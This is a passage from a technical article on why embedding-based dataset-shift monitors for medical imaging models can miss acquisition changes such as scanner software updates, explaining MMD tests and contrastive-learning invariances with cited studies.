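# Input changes that self-supervised and contrastive image encoders hide from shift detection

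## How a pretrained encoder can hide a change from a shift monitor

A shift monitor statistically compares recent images reaching a deployed model with a reference set from the period when the developers validated the model. It raises an alarm when the two sets differ by more than chance would explain. Its main advantage is that it needs no outcome labels. In a common design, a pretrained network called an encoder first turns each image into a fixed-length vector (the embedding), and a statistical test then compares the embeddings of the two sets. This takes little compute because developers don't retrain the encoder for monitoring, but a difference between old and new images can set off the alarm only if it also appears in the embeddings.

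Suppose a hospital uses a diagnostic model to read mammograms, and the manufacturer of its X-ray unit installs new image-processing software that increases the images' contrast. The radiologists adjust, but the model's decision threshold was set on the old images, so the model now recalls many more healthy women for further tests. The embedding monitor compares the new images with the reference set and detects no shift, because its encoder was trained to match each image with a copy of itself at a different contrast.

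The case is hypothetical, but its elements are common. *Survey of image processing settings used for mammography systems* (Mackenzie, Loveland and van Engen, 2025) covered 497 systems in the United Kingdom and found between two and seven versions of the acquisition software in use for each model of machine. Past updates had changed contrast levels, the appearance of the skin edge and the calibration of the exposure control, among other things. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023) simulated a software update by sharpening the images from one scanner, without altering contrast. The balance between a diagnostic model's sensitivity (the share of cancers that it flags) and specificity (the share of healthy cases that it does not flag) changed suddenly and substantially. A small reader study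 by Verboom and colleagues, reported in the trade press in AuntMinnieEurope's *Mammographic image quality impacts performance of AI more than radiologists*, did test contrast. It simulated five image faults on 80 mammograms, including high and low contrast, and the faults affected two commercial AI systems more than they affected 13 expert radiologists.

A change of this kind, in how a site captures or processes its images, is called acquisition shift. Examples are a new scanner, a different device setting or an update to the processing software. There is interest in monitoring the images themselves because outcomes take too long to reveal the damage, and reading the software version from the file header helps only in part. In breast screening, no diagnosis has been confirmed when the model reads the image, and *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer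 screening* used 39 months of follow-up to evaluate Google's mammography system on past NHS cases. Mackenzie and colleagues warn that header fields are sometimes empty or wrong. *Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI* (Soliman, 2026), a single-author preprint on CT, concludes that the header alone does not reveal the acquisition conditions that alter a model's behaviour.

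### The monitor, step by step

In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) ran a typical shift monitor on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs.

1. Collect a reference set that represents the data on which the developers validated the task model, that is, the deployed model that the monitor protects. The study used 2,000 chest X-rays, 1,000 retinal photographs, or 1,000 mammography exams of four images each.
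2. Collect incoming images over a rolling window. The study tried windows of 100 to 1,000 images, or 50 to 250 mammography exams.
3. Pass both sets through the same frozen encoder and keep the output of its last layer. Then reduce each embedding to its first 32 principal components, the directions along which embeddings vary most.
4. Apply a two-sample test, which asks whether two sets of data come from the same distribution.
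5. Raise an alarm if the test's p-value falls below a level fixed in advance, usually 5%.

Write $P$ for the distribution of reference images, $Q$ for that of incoming images, and $\phi$ for the encoder together with any resizing or normalising that precedes it. The encoder turns $P$ and $Q$ into two distributions of embeddings, $P_\phi$ and $Q_\phi$. The test in step 4 was the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define as the largest difference in averages over a restricted family of functions:

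$$\mathrm{MMD}(P_\phi,Q_\phi)=\sup_{\|f\|_{\mathcal H}\le 1}\Big(\mathbb E_{h\sim P_\phi}[f(h)]-\mathbb E_{h'\sim Q_\phi}[f(h')]\Big)$$

Here $f$ assigns a number to every embedding, $\mathbb E$ is the average of that number over a distribution, and $\sup$ gives the largest gap that any permitted $f$ achieves. The permitted functions are those with norm at most 1 in $\mathcal H$, a family of functions (a reproducing kernel Hilbert space) generated by a kernel $\kappa$, where $\kappa(h,\tilde h)$ is a similarity score for two embeddings. Without the limit on the norm, multiplying $f$ by a large constant could inflate any gap.

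In practice nobody searches through functions. Given $m$ reference embeddings $h_1,\dots,h_m$ and $n$ incoming embeddings $h'_1,\dots,h'_n$, similarity scores are enough to estimate the squared MMD:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2=\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}\kappa(h_i,h_j)+\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}\kappa(h'_i,h'_j)-\frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\kappa(h_i,h'_j)$$

The first term is the average similarity between two different reference embeddings, the middle term is the same average for the incoming embeddings, and the last term subtracts twice the average similarity across the two sets. If both sets come from one distribution, the three averages agree up to noise and the total is near zero, sometimes slightly below it. A clearly positive total means that embeddings resemble their own set more than the other. The shift-identification study measured similarity with the radial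 basis function kernel $\kappa(h,\tilde h)=\exp(-\|h-\tilde h\|^2/2\sigma)$, which equals 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The constant $\sigma$, which the study set to the median distance between all samples, controls how quickly the similarity falls with distance.

A value of 0.01 means nothing by itself. Kernel tests differ mainly in the statistic they use and in the way they set the threshold, as *A Scalable Nystrom-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations* (2025) notes, and a permutation test takes its threshold from the data. Pool all $m+n$ embeddings, deal them at random into one group of $m$ and one of $n$, compute the statistic again, and do this $B$ times. If $P_\phi$ and $Q_\phi$ are equal, the labels "reference" and "incoming" are arbitrary, and the original value should look like one more random deal. The p-value is

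$$p=\frac{1+\#\{\text{shuffled values at least as large as the original}\}}{B+1}.$$

If 20 of 999 shuffles reach the original value, $p$ is 21/1000, or 0.021, and a monitor at the 5% level raises an alarm. If it ran every week on unchanged images, it would still raise two or three false alarms a year.

Roschewitz and colleagues shuffled whole exams. The four mammograms of one exam resemble one another, so shuffling them separately would break up these clusters, make the shuffled values too small, and cause too many false alarms.

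### Why contrastive training rewards ignoring a change

Because of its training, the encoder favours some kinds of change over others according to their cause, which the test itself does not do. Contrastive learning pulls the embeddings of matched inputs together and pushes those of unmatched inputs apart. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) presents SimCLR, a simple and widely used example. It is self-supervised, meaning it needs no labels or captions.

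Each training step starts with a batch of $N$ images. The procedure alters every image twice at random, by operations such as cropping, colour distortion and blur (augmentations), and so obtains $2N$ views. Two views of the same image form a positive pair. For either of them, the other $2(N-1)$ views serve as negatives. The encoder turns view $i$ into an embedding $h_i$, and a small extra network $g$, the projection head, turns the embedding into $z_i=g(h_i)$. For a positive pair $(i,j)$ the loss is

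$$\ell_{i,j}=-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones), the sum runs over all the other views in the batch, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes near from less near. The fraction acts like a probability: it measures how clearly the similarities single out $j$, among all the candidates, as the partner of $i$. Training adjusts the encoder and the head to bring the loss down.

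A toy batch of two images shows how training can lead an encoder to ignore image contrast. Each of the four views has one partner and two negatives. Let the negatives have similarity 0 and let $\tau=0.5$. If a difference in contrast between the two views of an image leaves their similarity at 0.6, the loss is 0.47. If the network learns to ignore contrast and the similarity rises to 0.9, the loss drops to 0.29 without any change in how the network represents the objects in the images.

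The same argument applies to anything that varies between the two views. The random alteration does not depend on the picture, so any trace of it in $z$ is useless for finding the partner and only lowers the similarity of the positive pair. The loss falls when $z$ encodes features that both views share and other images lack. Chen and colleagues chose strong colour distortion because crops from one photograph mostly have similar colour histograms, and they conjectured that a network could match the crops by colour alone without learning anything about objects. Distorting the colours prevents this, which helps recognition. But it also makes a contrast update at the scanner harder for a monitor to detect, because the update turns each image into something close to an augmented view of itself.

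How much information about the change is lost depends on which layer's output the monitor uses. SimCLR's training loss is applied to $z = g(h)$, the output of the projection head $g$, but after training, users discard the head and keep its input, $h$. Chen and colleagues trained small classifiers on $h$ and on $g(h)$ to identify which transformation had been applied to an image. For the last three rows below, they had added the transformation being tested to the training augmentations.

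| What the classifier had to tell | Random guess (%) | From $h$ (%) | From $g(h)$ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour or greyscale | 80 | 99.3 | 97.4 |
| Rotation by 0°, 90°, 180° or 270° | 25 | 67.6 | 25.6 |
| Original or with Gaussian noise | 50 | 99.5 | 59.6 |
| Original or edge-filtered (Sobel) | 50 | 96.6 | 56.3 |

From the head's output, a classifier can only guess at rotation and does little better than guessing at noise. The encoder's output, which feeds the head, still holds most of this information. A monitor should therefore read the encoder's output and never the head's, though it is easy to pick the wrong one when a software package exposes both. The loss encourages invariance, meaning that an embedding stays the same or nearly so under a given change, but does not guarantee it. The colour row shows this: after training with colour distortion, a classifier could still tell colour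 from greyscale almost every time, even from the head's output.

Some developers deliberately train encoders to disregard scanner differences, so that models built on them work on images from unfamiliar machines. In *Robust image representations with counterfactual contrastive learning*, Roschewitz, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) used a generative model to synthesise how an image would have looked from a different scanner, and paired each real image with its synthetic counterpart as a positive pair. An encoder that learns to disregard the scanner well seems a poor choice for detecting a change of scanner. Roschewitz and colleagues also argue that the generic colour and intensity changes used in ordinary contrastive training cannot realistically reproduce the complex effect of new hardware or processing software. An encoder trained the ordinary way may therefore not disregard every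 effect of a real scanner change, and the remaining effects can still appear in the embeddings that the monitor tests.

In dataset-shift experiments, Roschewitz and colleagues found that SimCLR-trained encoders detected acquisition shifts at substantially higher rates than encoders trained on class labels. One reason may be that training with labels also discards information that the classes do not require. These results do not support a general distrust of contrastive encoders.

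### Strict and practical blind spots

A blind spot is an input change that a given encoder and test together fail to detect at the sample size in use. More data makes some of these changes detectable but does not help with others.

Call a blind spot strict if the image distributions differ while the embedding distributions are equal: $P\neq Q$ but $P_\phi=Q_\phi$. The plainest way to get one is exact invariance, $\phi(t(x))=\phi(x)$ for every image $x$, where $t$ is the change. Learned weights seldom achieve this exactly. Preprocessing can. Suppose the monitor standardises every image before encoding it, by subtracting the image's mean brightness and dividing by its standard deviation, and suppose the software update replaces each pixel value $x$ by $ax+b$ with $a>0$, a simple change of contrast and brightness. The mean $\mu$ becomes $a\mu+b$, the standard deviation $s$ becomes $as$, and

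$$\frac{(ax+b)-(a\mu+b)}{as}=\frac{x-\mu}{s}.$$

Apart from rounding and clipping, the encoder receives the same numbers as before the update. The update does no harm if the task model standardises its input in the same way. But if the task model uses the raw pixel values, the update can affect its predictions, and the monitor cannot detect the cause.

A change can fall in a strict blind spot even if it alters the embeddings of individual images, as long as the distribution of embeddings stays the same. For example, if each embedding is a single number and the embeddings are spread evenly between −1 and 1, a change that flips their sign gives nearly every image a new embedding but leaves the distribution unchanged.

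No test on the embeddings can undo a strict blind spot, and the proof is short. Let $T$ be any rule that takes the two sets of embeddings and returns "alarm" or "no alarm". It may be MMD with any kernel, a classifier that an engineer trains afresh on every batch, or a method nobody has invented yet. Its decision depends on the images only through their embeddings. If the incoming images are independent draws from $Q$, their embeddings are independent draws from $Q_\phi$, which is the same distribution as $P_\phi$. Therefore

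$$\Pr(T=\text{alarm}\mid \text{images from }Q)=\Pr(T=\text{alarm}\mid\text{images from }P)\le\alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the permitted rate of false alarms. The left-hand side is the test's power, the probability that it reports a shift that is present. At the 5% level it is at most 5%, by luck, whether the window holds a hundred images or a million. The only way out is information that did not pass through this encoder: the pixels, the file header, the task model's own outputs, or a different encoder.

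MMD can miss a change because of its kernel rather than the encoder. With the plain dot product as kernel, MMD compares only the averages of the two sets, so it misses a change that widens the spread of the embeddings around the same average. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test for Functional Data* (2020) defines a kernel as characteristic if no two of the distributions under consideration have the same kernel average, in which case MMD is zero only when the distributions are equal. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) points out that the Gaussian kernel, another name for the radial basis function above, has this property for vectors of real numbers. With that kernel and unlimited data, only strict blind spots remain. The reduction to 32 principal components comes before the kernel and hides any change confined to the dropped directions, so it counts here as part of $\phi$.

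A blind spot is practical if $P_\phi$ and $Q_\phi$ differ, but by too little for the test to detect at the given sample size. Learned invariance mostly produces blind spots of this kind, because training draws embeddings together without making them coincide. Whether a change falls in such a blind spot depends on $m$, $n$, the false-alarm level and the power the user requires, so a claim that a monitor can or cannot detect a change is incomplete without them. When Roschewitz and colleagues altered the proportion of women in sets of chest X-rays, tests on self-supervised encoders detected the change 85% of the time on average with 250 images, and every time with 1,000. Detection also depended on the encoder. With two encoders trained on labels, the test failed to detect a fall from 44% to 25% women in one of the datasets, even with large test sets.

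Larger windows take longer to fill. In their 2023 simulations of scanner changes, Roschewitz and colleagues assumed 250 screening cases a week. At that rate, a window of 1,000 patients takes four weeks to fill, during which the task model keeps processing the altered images.

### Three questions behind a missing alarm

When the hospital's monitor raises no alarm after the software update, there can be quite different reasons, and they call for different remedies.

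Whether the embedding still contains the change is a question about the encoder alone. An engineer can investigate it by training a probe, a small classifier on the frozen embeddings, to separate images from before and after the update. If the probe succeeds on images it wasn't trained on, the embedding contains the change. If it fails, the change may still be there, since a better probe or more examples might have succeeded. But if several probes fail, it is sensible to change the encoder or monitor something else.

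Whether the test responds to a change depends on the encoder, the kernel and the sample size together. A probe learns from labelled examples which direction in the embedding corresponds to the change. MMD doesn't use these labels, so the change has to stand out from all the other differences between patients' images. A probe can therefore easily detect a change in the embedding while the monitor stays below its threshold. In that case, more images or a test aimed more directly at the change may be enough to detect it with the same encoder.

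Neither the embedding nor the p-value can show whether a change harms the task model, because harm depends on what that model does with the image. *The impact of updated imaging software* (Cai, Golatta and colleagues, 2025) tested three diagnostic models on ultrasound stiffness measurements of 385 breast lesions, taken once with the old software and once with the new. It scored the models by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a model ranks a malignant lesion above a benign one. Two models improved, from 0.902 to 0.941 and from 0.872 to 0.934. The third got worse, from 0.894 to 0.847, a drop that was only just significant ($p=0.045$). For the two that improved, an alarm would have correctly detected the shift, but treating it as a warning of harm would have been a mistake.

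The choice of performance measure also matters. In the 2023 study, Roschewitz and colleagues tested a mammography model on images from a make of scanner absent from its training data. The model still ranked cases well, but with the old decision threshold its Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) was only 0.295. Realigning its scores to the old distribution, without retraining or changing the ranking, raised the index to 0.651. The same correction barely changed the index on two other makes.

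## What each pretraining method teaches an encoder to ignore

An engineer can predict part of what an encoder will miss, before running any images through it, by comparing the acquisition changes that could occur at the site with the augmentations used to train the encoder. Acquisition changes include a new exposure setting, a different contrast curve in the processing software, a lens that drifts out of focus, or a technician who frames the subject more tightly. Papers tend to list the augmentations and their strengths in an appendix, and the training code has to contain them. If an acquisition change resembles one of the augmentations, training has pushed the encoder towards ignoring that change.

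### From site changes to augmentations

The table compares the two lists for SimCLR, whose settings Chen and colleagues give in full, and for MoCo v2, a similar contrastive method. Ericsson and Gouk (2021) list the MoCo v2 settings in *Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?*

| Change at the site | Closest augmentation | SimCLR | MoCo v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Brightness | Adds or subtracts up to 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 | Multiplies by 0.6 to 1.4 |
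| Contrast curve | Contrast | Multiplies by 0.2 to 1.8 | Multiplies by 0.6 to 1.4 |
| White balance, colour of the light | Saturation | Multiplies by 0.2 to 1.8 | Multiplies by 0.6 to 1.4 |
| White balance, colour of the light | Hue | Up to 72° round the colour circle | Up to 36° |
| White balance, loss of colour | Conversion to greyscale | 20% of views | 20% of views |
| Field of view, zoom, framing | Random crop, resized to a fixed size | 8% to 100% of the area | 20% to 100% of the area |
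| Focus | Gaussian blur | Standard deviation of 0.1 to 2.0 pixels, 50% of views | The same |
| Mirrored image | Left-right flip | 50% of views | 50% of views |
| Sharpening, noise, compression | None | – | – |

Both methods apply the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue adjustments together, to 80% of views.

Some of these matches are loose. A change of white balance multiplies the red, green and blue channels by different amounts, which tints grey surfaces. None of the four colour adjustments in MoCo v2 can do this, since each leaves a grey pixel grey. Only the greyscale conversion trains the encoder to ignore such a tint, because it removes the tint from one view while the other may keep it. For simplicity, *An Augmentation-Aware Theory for Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) models colour distortion as a separate brightness factor for each channel, which describes a white-balance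 change better than it describes MoCo v2's adjustments.

What an encoder learns to ignore depends on how often an augmentation is applied as well as how strong it is. Each view has a 50% chance of blur, so in a quarter of positive pairs both views keep the photograph's own sharpness, which can still help to match them. Colour can help far less often, because both views skip the colour adjustments and the greyscale conversion in only $(0.2\times0.8)^2$ of pairs, or about 2.6%. On these numbers, a change of colour should be harder for a monitor to detect than a change of focus.

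Developers choose augmentations to raise recognition scores, without considering monitoring. In 100-epoch runs of SimCLR, adding blur raised the accuracy of a linear classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, from 63.2% to 64.5%, and removing the flip lowered it to 63.4%. Chen and colleagues gained another 0.7 points on their best model of the same size by using a broader set of augmentations that included motion blur and edge filtering. An engineer therefore can't tell from the name SimCLR whether a particular set of weights was trained with motion blur. The same caution applies to newer encoders such as MoCo v3, DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP. Settings differ even between SimCLR and MoCo v2, so each encoder needs its own table, filled in from the paper or code behind the exact weights in use.

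Masked autoencoders learn by filling in hidden parts of an image, so they have no second view to match. A network completes a blurred picture more accurately if its embedding registers the blur. Cropping or recolouring the picture before hiding parts of it changes the input and the target together, so ignoring the change doesn't lower the loss. The objective therefore favours embeddings that keep the information contrastive training discards.

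### Changes that preprocessing deletes

An encoder can only respond to what is left after resizing, cropping and normalisation. To evaluate fine-tuned SimCLR models, Chen and colleagues resize each image to 256 by 256 pixels and keep the central 224 by 224, which discards the outer 23% of the area. If a software update alters only text labels in the discarded corners of an X-ray, the encoder receives the same pixels as before.

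Resizing also removes fine detail. If a scanner produces images 2,560 pixels wide, shrinking them to 256 averages each 10-by-10 block of pixels into one. Noise that varies independently from pixel to pixel falls to a tenth of its original size, and a blur with a standard deviation of 3 pixels shrinks to 0.3, near the weakest blur in SimCLR's training range. A task model that reads the image at full resolution still receives all the noise and blur.

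Only some kinds of normalisation lose information. The MoCo v2 code subtracts a mean from each colour channel and divides by a standard deviation, using the same values for every image, so this step is reversible. Standardising each image by its own mean and standard deviation removes uniform changes in brightness and contrast, as shown in the algebra for the software update. Converting every image to greyscale removes changes that affect only colour.

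An engineer can check for such losses without the encoder by simulating a change on a few hundred images and comparing the preprocessed images with and without it. If the two versions match up to rounding, the change lies in a strict blind spot, however the encoder was trained.

### A theorem about content and style

For changes that do reach the encoder, *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) gives a mathematical account of what contrastive training removes. It models every image as generated from hidden variables, $x=f(c,s)$, where the content $c$ is everything the augmentations never alter and the style $s$ is everything they may alter. An augmented copy is $\tilde x=f(c,\tilde s)$, with the same content and at least partly new style. These definitions don't depend on importance, so if blur is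 among the augmentations, focus counts as style even when a radiologist depends on it.

The theorem closest to practice concerns a network $g$ that minimises

$$\mathcal L(g)=\mathbb E\big[\|g(x)-g(\tilde x)\|^2\big]-H(g(x)).$$

The first term is the average squared distance between the outputs for an image and its augmented copy. The second, $H$, is the entropy of the outputs, which is large when they spread evenly over the available space. Without the second term, a network could make the first zero by giving every image the same output. SimCLR's loss approximates this objective when there are many negatives, because pushing the negatives apart spreads the outputs.

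Let $g$ be smooth, with one output between 0 and 1 for each content variable. The theorem states that any such $g$ that minimises $\mathcal L$ has the form $g(x)=h(c)$, where $h$ is invertible. The output then contains all of the content and none of the style. This requires several conditions:

- The map $f$ is smooth and has a smooth inverse, so two different combinations of content and style never give the same image.
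- The hidden variables are continuous, and almost every combination of them has positive probability density.
- The augmentations leave the content exactly as it was.
- Each style variable has some chance of changing, and when it does, its new value can fall anywhere within some neighbourhood of the old one.

The proof starts from a function whose outputs depend only on content and are spread evenly over the output space. This function achieves both zero distance and maximum entropy, so every other minimiser must too. A network whose output depended on style would, with positive probability, give different outputs for the two images in a positive pair, so its distance could not be zero. The even spread also forces $h$ to be invertible, so the network cannot discard content.

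Suppose a new scanner changes the style variables but not the mix of patients, so the distribution of $c$ stays the same. The distribution of $h(c)$ then stays the same too, and the scanner change lies in a strict blind spot of any shift monitor that uses $g(x)$ as its embedding.

The last condition on the list requires only that new style values fall near the old ones, so weak augmentations are enough in theory. If a smooth output never responds to small steps in style, it can't respond to a long series of them. But this reasoning applies only to style values that occur in the training images. A setting on a new scanner may produce images unlike any of those, and the theorem doesn't cover how the network treats them.

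### Where the conditions fail

The theorem also assumes unlimited data and a perfectly minimized loss, and it describes the output that the loss is computed on. In SimCLR, this is the projection head's output, which a monitor should not use. Von Kügelgen and colleagues therefore tested how well the result holds in practice.

The first experiment used simulated data with five content and five style variables. After contrastive training, predictors estimated each group from the network's output, and their accuracy was measured by $R^2$, the share of the variation they recovered. Content scored between 0.98 and 1.00 in every setting. Style scored 0.07 when all the variables were independent, 0.37 when variables within each group were correlated, and 0.80 when content also influenced style.

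The 0.80 could partly reflect how sick the patients are rather than which scanner was used. Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients with a portable scanner. An embedding that contained only signs of illness would still predict the scanner fairly well. If the hospital then replaced the scanner and kept the same patients, the embedding would not change. A probe trained on ordinary hospital data could thus predict the scanner from an embedding that doesn't respond to scanner changes. Testing with pairs of images that differ only in the scanner avoids this error.

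The second experiment used rendered pictures of seven kinds of object, in which the researchers knew the position, rotation and colour of everything. The table gives classifier accuracy for object class, where guessing would score about 0.14, and $R^2$ in the other columns.

| Augmentations in training | Object class | Object position | Spotlight position | Background hue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
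| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| Rotation | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.99 |

Training with colour distortion made the encoder ignore background hue, as the theorem predicts, and training with crops made it ignore position. When the two were combined, the encoder retained position. This is likely because crops alone let the encoder match views by their colours, a shortcut that Chen and colleagues suspected in photographs, and colour distortion prevents this. An engineer therefore can't determine what an encoder ignores by considering each augmentation separately. The same interaction appears in real photographs. *An Augmentation-Aware Theory for Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* points to SimCLR's results, in which a linear classifier reached 56.3% accuracy after training with crops and colour distortion, against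 18.8% with colour distortion alone.

Altering a finished image can also affect an encoder differently from altering the scene. When von Kügelgen and colleagues changed the hues in the rendering software, the network identified the object class every time, compared with 42% of the time when they distorted the colours of the finished image. Colour distortion produces combinations of colours that the renderer never would, and image-level augmentations tend to alter several hidden variables together. The researchers ask users to remember, particularly in medical imaging, that the choice of augmentations determines what counts as content.

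Extra output dimensions help a monitor detect shifts. When the output had more dimensions than there were content variables, the network used the extra ones to encode some of the style, because that raised the entropy. The embeddings in common use are large, and SimCLR's ResNet-50 produces 2,048 numbers. Chen and colleagues examined a linear projection head and found that its matrix had relatively few large eigenvalues. The head therefore suppresses most directions in the embedding it receives, and some traces of the augmentations may survive in those directions of the embedding.

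Using the layer before the head does not always recover information lost in training. In the rendered pictures, after training with small crops and colour distortion, $R^2$ for background hue rose from 0.02 at the final layer to 0.58 one layer earlier. After training with large crops and colour distortion, it was 0.01 at both layers. Von Kügelgen and colleagues concluded that the earlier layer mostly restores lost content and adds little style. Chen and colleagues' results suggest a larger benefit, because their classifiers identified noise and edge filtering almost perfectly from SimCLR's encoder output. Both results can be correct, since the two studies tested different networks, images and properties.

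### Early measurements on photographs

In *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020) measured how much rotation information an encoder loses when random rotations are added to its training augmentations. They trained two MoCo v2 encoders on about 125,000 ImageNet photographs from 100 classes, one with the usual augmentations and the other with random rotations by 90°, 180° or 270° as well. They then froze each encoder and trained a linear classifier on top to recognise which of four ways an image was turned. The classifier scored 61.1% with the usual encoder and 43.3% with the one trained on rotations, compared with 25% for guessing.

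In a further run, both views of an image always received the same rotation. The views then shared the angle, so by the content-style argument the network should have kept it, but accuracy rose only to 45.5%. Xiao and colleagues took this to mean that adjusting the distribution of training images cannot easily repair the loss. The result also suggests that part of the loss has a cause other than the pressure to ignore rotation. Perhaps a network that often trains on rotated images is less likely to learn which direction is up.

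Their evidence on colour is weaker. They built an encoder with several output branches and tested it on photographs of 1,010 species. Adding the colour-sensitive branch raised accuracy from 38.5% to 42.9%, which suggests that the other features lacked useful colour information. But adding a texture-sensitive branch instead raised it to 43.0%, and a rotation-sensitive one raised it to 41.4%, so some of the gain may come just from having more features.

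These results concern artificial changes, so Ericsson and Gouk tested whether the invariances carry over to changes made by real cameras and lights. They trained three MoCo v2 encoders on ImageNet for 200 epochs each. The Spatial encoder used only crops and flips, the Appearance encoder used only colour changes, greyscale and blur, and the Default encoder used all of these. They standardised the embeddings and measured the cosine similarity between two pictures of the same thing. A similarity of 1 means the encoder is completely invariant to the difference between the pictures.

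With artificial changes, the encoders differed as their training augmentations would suggest. Under hue changes, similarity was 0.99 for the Appearance encoder, 0.93 for Default and 0.42 for Spatial. Under rotation the order reversed, with 0.09 for Appearance, 0.45 for Default and 0.70 for Spatial. Invariance also extended to changes that weren't used in training. None of the encoders had trained with sharpening, yet similarity was 0.91 for Appearance and 0.71 for Default, compared with 0.50 for Spatial. Roschewitz and colleagues used sharpening to simulate a mammography software update, and an engineer who checked only for an exact match in the table above would have expected it to change the encoder's output.

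Ericsson and Gouk studied real changes using photo collections in which photographers had varied one condition at a time. The table also includes an encoder with random weights and one trained on class labels.

| Real change | Random weights | Class labels | Default | Spatial | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour temperature of the light, on textures | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
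| Exposure | 0.41 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Blur | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Viewpoint, on objects | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| Moving spotlight, on objects | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.79 |

Training with colour changes also made the encoder more stable under real changes in exposure and lighting. However, the encoder most stable under colour changes was the least stable of the three under changes of viewpoint. The Default encoder mostly fell in between, as did four other self-supervised methods (BYOL, SwAV, Barlow Twins and DINO). This trade-off is useful when choosing between encoders, because one that strongly hides colour changes may respond well to changes in framing.

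The spotlight row is an exception to the matching of augmentations to changes, because crops and flips helped more with lighting than colour and brightness augmentations did. The scenes were dark, so moving the lamp lit up a different part of the object, which resembled a different crop to the encoder.

Invariance is hard to predict outside the range used in training, as the results for blur show. In the artificial tests, the standard deviation of the blur went up to 20 pixels, ten times the training maximum, and the Default encoder's similarity was only 0.29. An encoder trained on class labels, without blur, also scored 0.29. The Appearance encoder reached 0.73, although it was trained on the same range of blur as Default, so range alone can't explain the results. The crops in Default's training probably reduced its invariance to blur. A strong loss of focus may therefore be detectable with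 an encoder trained on weak blur, but an engineer should test this at the strengths expected on site.

Many of the invariances were still growing after 200 epochs, so two encoders trained with the same augmentations may hide a change to different degrees if one trained for longer.

Embeddings can retain information about a change even when their similarity stays high. Ericsson and Gouk used their embeddings to predict properties of the rendered pictures described above. From the Appearance encoder, they recovered the colour of the background with an $R^2$ of 0.88, but the colour of the spotlight with only 0.22, compared with 0.91 for the spotlight from the Spatial encoder. Cosine similarity is also averaged over individual images, while a monitor compares whole sets. If every embedding moves slightly in the same direction, a test with enough images may still detect the shift.

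### The argument that augmentations do something else

Tables of augmentations predict blind spots only to the extent that augmentations teach invariance. *Feature Dropout* (Tamkin, Glasgow and colleagues, 2022) disputes that teaching invariance is their only role. It points out that repeated brightening turns any photograph white, so an encoder completely invariant to brightness would have to give all photographs the same embedding. It also notes that developers could make an encoder ignore colour by converting every image to greyscale. They avoid this because many tasks, such as identifying birds, need colour.

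In their account, augmentations act as feature dropout by sometimes making an easy feature unreliable, so the network has to learn other features too. The easy feature can still remain in the embedding.

Tamkin and colleagues tested whether training removes whatever the augmentations damage. They pasted digits, shapes or letters onto small photographs and trained SimCLR encoders on the results, using a viewmaker to produce the augmentations. A viewmaker is a second network that learns to alter images, within a fixed limit, to make the matching task as hard as possible. It often disguised the pasted digit, so two views of one image might not share a recognisable digit. The embedding still retained the digit, and a linear classifier identified it with 94.3% accuracy, against 86.7% for an encoder trained with SimCLR's standard augmentations. Accuracy on the photographs was also higher, at 69.3%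 against 58.8%. With letters, the viewmaker gave better accuracy on the letters (96.9% against 94.1%) but worse accuracy on the photographs (71.9% against 74.8%).

A simple linear model shows how this can happen. Let $u$ and $v$ be two views of an image, and let $\mu_k$ be the direction of feature $k$ in the data. The feature's values in the two views are related by

$$v_k^\top\mu_k=\alpha_k\,u_k^\top\mu_k+\sqrt{1-\alpha_k^2}\;\xi,$$

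where $\xi$ is random noise and $\alpha_k$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\alpha_k=1$ the augmentation leaves the feature alone, and at $\alpha_k=0$ it destroys all connection between the views. In between, the feature still helps to match them, and training can learn it. Tamkin and colleagues proved that adding noise to one feature that the network has partly learned makes the next training step improve the other features more, on average, provided that the network has not already learned those others too well and its weights are small.

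This seems to contradict the content-style theorem, in which any chance that a style variable changes is enough to remove it entirely. Capacity explains much of the disagreement. The theorem gives the network exactly one output for each content variable, so keeping style would mean losing content. Von Kügelgen and colleagues themselves found that a network with extra outputs keeps some style. An embedding of 2,048 numbers probably has room for an unreliable feature, so the feature-dropout account more realistically describes what a monitor reads.

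However, the brightness argument does not rule out strong invariance over a moderate range. Training alters each view once and within limits, so it can produce such invariance without merging all images, and Ericsson and Gouk's similarities of 0.90 and above show that it does. The viewmaker experiments used four synthetic datasets (one of them audio), and the proof covers only linear networks. Feature dropout is a reason to expect some trace of colour or blur to survive contrastive training, but the trace may be too faint for a monitor's two-sample test to detect at the usual window size.

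### Two predictions for encoders trained on captions

Image-text encoders such as CLIP and SigLIP learn by matching images with their captions, and the same theory leads to opposite predictions for them.

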